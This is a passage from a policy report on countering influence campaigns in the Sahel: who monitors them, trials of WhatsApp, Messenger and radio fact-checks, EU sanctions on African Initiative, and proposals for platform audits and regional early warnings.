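Other monitoring continues. Meta and OpenAI publish threat reports, VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service monitor Russian activity, and Code for Africa traced the invented scholar Manuel Godsin. Insecurity Insight, which works on the safety of aid workers, has monitored social media in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger for well over a year (*Let's Say No To Gender-Based Violence*, 2025). Its work is local and fairly small. In January 2026 it analysed 142 comments under eight media posts about Donald Trump's withdrawal from international organisations, and 81% of them came from Niger (Insecurity Insight). It studies how people talk about aid and does not try to identify who controls an account.

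Many of the remaining investigators are also parties to the contest. VIGINUM is a French government agency, and *Russian Influence Tradecraft in the Central Sahel (2019-2025)* (Smart, 2026) was written for a Ukrainian government office. Their findings about Russia can still be correct, and several match evidence from Meta, OpenAI or leaked documents. But it is hard to imagine VIGINUM exposing a network linked to the French military, like the one an American company found and American researchers described in 2020. If the Americans do less of this work, the public record will probably show fewer Western operations, even if the number of operations has not fallen.

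### What trials of corrections found

The best evidence that corrections work without a regulator comes from phone-based experiments in other African countries. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Bowles, Larreguy and Liu worked with a trusted Zimbabwean civil society organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. They randomly varied when subscribers received messages correcting falsehoods about Covid-19, then surveyed 864 of them. Those who had received the messages scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions about the virus.

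The researchers also estimated that potentially harmful behaviour, such as breaking lockdown rules, fell by 30 percentage points. They used a list experiment, in which people report how many things on a list they have done but not which ones. Only some people's lists include the sensitive item, and the difference in average counts between the two groups shows how common the behaviour is. The method protects people who break rules, but it needs large samples to be precise, so 30 points is a rough figure.

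The subscribers had chosen to hear from the organisation that sent the messages, and only about 3% of them were in the survey. The correct answers also matched public health advice. A WhatsApp message that contradicts the army about a massacre would meet more resistance, and the sender might go to prison.

A later trial tested whether the effect lasts beyond single messages. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (2025), Bowles and colleagues encouraged South Africans to follow fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months, as text messages or podcasts. Participants learned much of the content and became better at recognising new falsehoods about politics and health, especially those who received short texts. For Malian and Burkinabè groups, which are investing in audio, this is more a reason to keep audio short than to abandon it, because literacy is much lower there than in South Africa and texts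 don't help people who can't read them.

Changing what people share seems to be harder. Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) tested several interventions on about 15,000 Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria. A prompt to think about accuracy reduced intention to share Covid-19 misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, about 5% of the level without it. Warning labels and suggestions of related articles, which platforms use, had no detectable effect. The study measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

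Evidence about radio is weaker, although radio reaches far more people. Fondation Hirondelle (2025) reports that its studios in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger made joint programmes in 12 languages for 202 radio stations and 12 television stations, with an audience of 7 million. Those people could have heard a correction, but the figure doesn't measure how many believed it. Fasocheck judges its effect from listening clubs, whose members discuss programmes, and Benbere surveys its audience after broadcasts. Olivier Ribouis, who ran a local-language project in Benin, told Kutemba that the effect could not be quantified. Researchers could test the effect fairly easily by giving a correction to randomly chosen community stations and later asking listeners about the rumour, both in those stations' areas and in others.

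Such work is also fragile. Ribouis's project ended after about seven months when the money ran out, though one partner station carried on alone. A correction on a local station has advantages over a foreign broadcaster's because it comes in a language and voice that listeners know, and it doesn't carry the suspicion that many Malians have of French media. Its main limit is that a station can't safely correct the government if it could lose its licence.

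### Exposure and sanctions

Publicly exposing an operation can work where editors are free to respond, as two newspapers did when they removed Manuel Godsin's articles. French, British and EU agencies published a joint report on African Initiative in June 2025, but it is less likely to have had that effect in the Sahel. Governments there welcome African Initiative, and stations that might report the findings to Malians risk losing their licences.

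In December 2024 the European Union sanctioned African Initiative and its head, Artem Kureyev. It also sanctioned Harouna Douamba, whose network in the Central African Republic Facebook had removed in 2021, and his Pan-African Group for Trade and Investment. Sanctions freeze assets in Europe, ban travel there and put an official accusation on record. They can hurt an influencer who lives or earns money in Europe, but a network that receives roubles in cash from Saint Petersburg has less to lose. They may even help influencers such as Nathalie Yamb, sanctioned by the EU in 2025, who can present the measure to her followers as proof that Europe fears her.

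People can also be wrongly accused of involvement in foreign influence, as the editor Olivier Monodji was when Chad jailed him. Publishing the names of sponsors, middlemen and paid outlets is safer when the evidence shows who took part knowingly and who was deceived.

### Rules for governments that break them

In March 2025 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, passed a resolution on information integrity online. According to ISS African Futures' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, it asks the Union's special rapporteur on freedom of expression to develop guidelines, and invites civil society, regulators and African technology companies to monitor platforms' performance together. Joint monitoring would be useful because platforms publish little about Africa. But the resolution is not binding, and the regulators it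 invites to help would include those of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger.

ISS African Futures warns that governments use foreign-agent and cybercrime laws against civil society by treating domestic criticism as a foreign attempt to destabilise them. The Company planned to have Tournons la Page blocked in this way, under a foreign-agents law.

Schroeder and colleagues propose a more detailed system with several layers, so that no single institution decides what is true:

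- Platforms would look for signs of coordination, such as timing and organisation, open their data to independent researchers and accept audits that cover African countries.
- Accounts could prove that a real person is behind them without revealing who it is.
- Donors and governments would support local fact-checkers, community radio and translation of corrections into local languages.
- Regional organisations would share early warnings about campaigns, particularly before elections and during ceasefire talks.

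The first layer fits the problem best, because an investigator can show that nine pages have one owner without deciding whether their stories are true. It also doesn't need a hostile regulator's cooperation. But a platform that acts against a government's own network may provoke a shutdown. Schroeder and colleagues note that Uganda blocked social media during its 2021 election after Facebook removed accounts linked to the government. They don't say how a platform should weigh removing a government's fake accounts against the risk that the whole country loses access.

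Proof of personhood would make it harder to run hundreds of invented accounts, but it would do little against the freelancers whom Russian sponsors hire in Mali and Burkina Faso, since they are real people. It could also expose dissidents. Schroeder and colleagues point to Egypt, where opponents of the regime protected themselves by using accounts without personal details, and call for pseudonyms and legal protection against unmasking. In Niger, the legal protection would depend on the authorities who jail journalists. A platform could avoid relying on them by storing no link between the proof and a name, so that a court would have no such record to demand.

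Schroeder and colleagues name three organisations that could run the regional layer: the African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS, and IGAD, which covers the Horn of Africa. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have left ECOWAS, the Central African Republic never belonged to it, and none of the four belongs to IGAD. That leaves the African Union, which suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after their coups. Warnings could still go to radio stations, fact-checkers and neighbouring countries without passing through the governments concerned.

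Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that global AI rules are not enough without strong national institutions, and recommend that African states set up their own bodies to oversee AI. Their own cases show the danger that such a body might regulate the opposition's use of AI and overlook the government's. During Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill, networks of accounts with AI-generated profile pictures promoted pro-government hashtags, and fake images of protesters with Russian flags gave the impression of foreign meddling. A former Ethiopian state minister shared an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire an Eritrean port. Independent appointments and the right to appeal would help, but a government can remove such safeguards, as Burkina Faso's junta did when it changed the law under which the regulator's president was elected.

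Some of the most useful fact-checking may therefore happen in other African countries. ISS African Futures reports that posts glorifying Ibrahim Traoré often come from outside Burkina Faso, and *AI content misinformation about Burkina Faso* (Rakgomo, 2026) describes a campaign that increasingly targets the rest of West Africa and the African diaspora. Fact-checkers in Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya can tell those viewers that a video is fake without the Burkinabè government's permission, and their own governments have started national digital literacy programmes. These efforts would do less for people in Burkina Faso who hear the same story on the radio.
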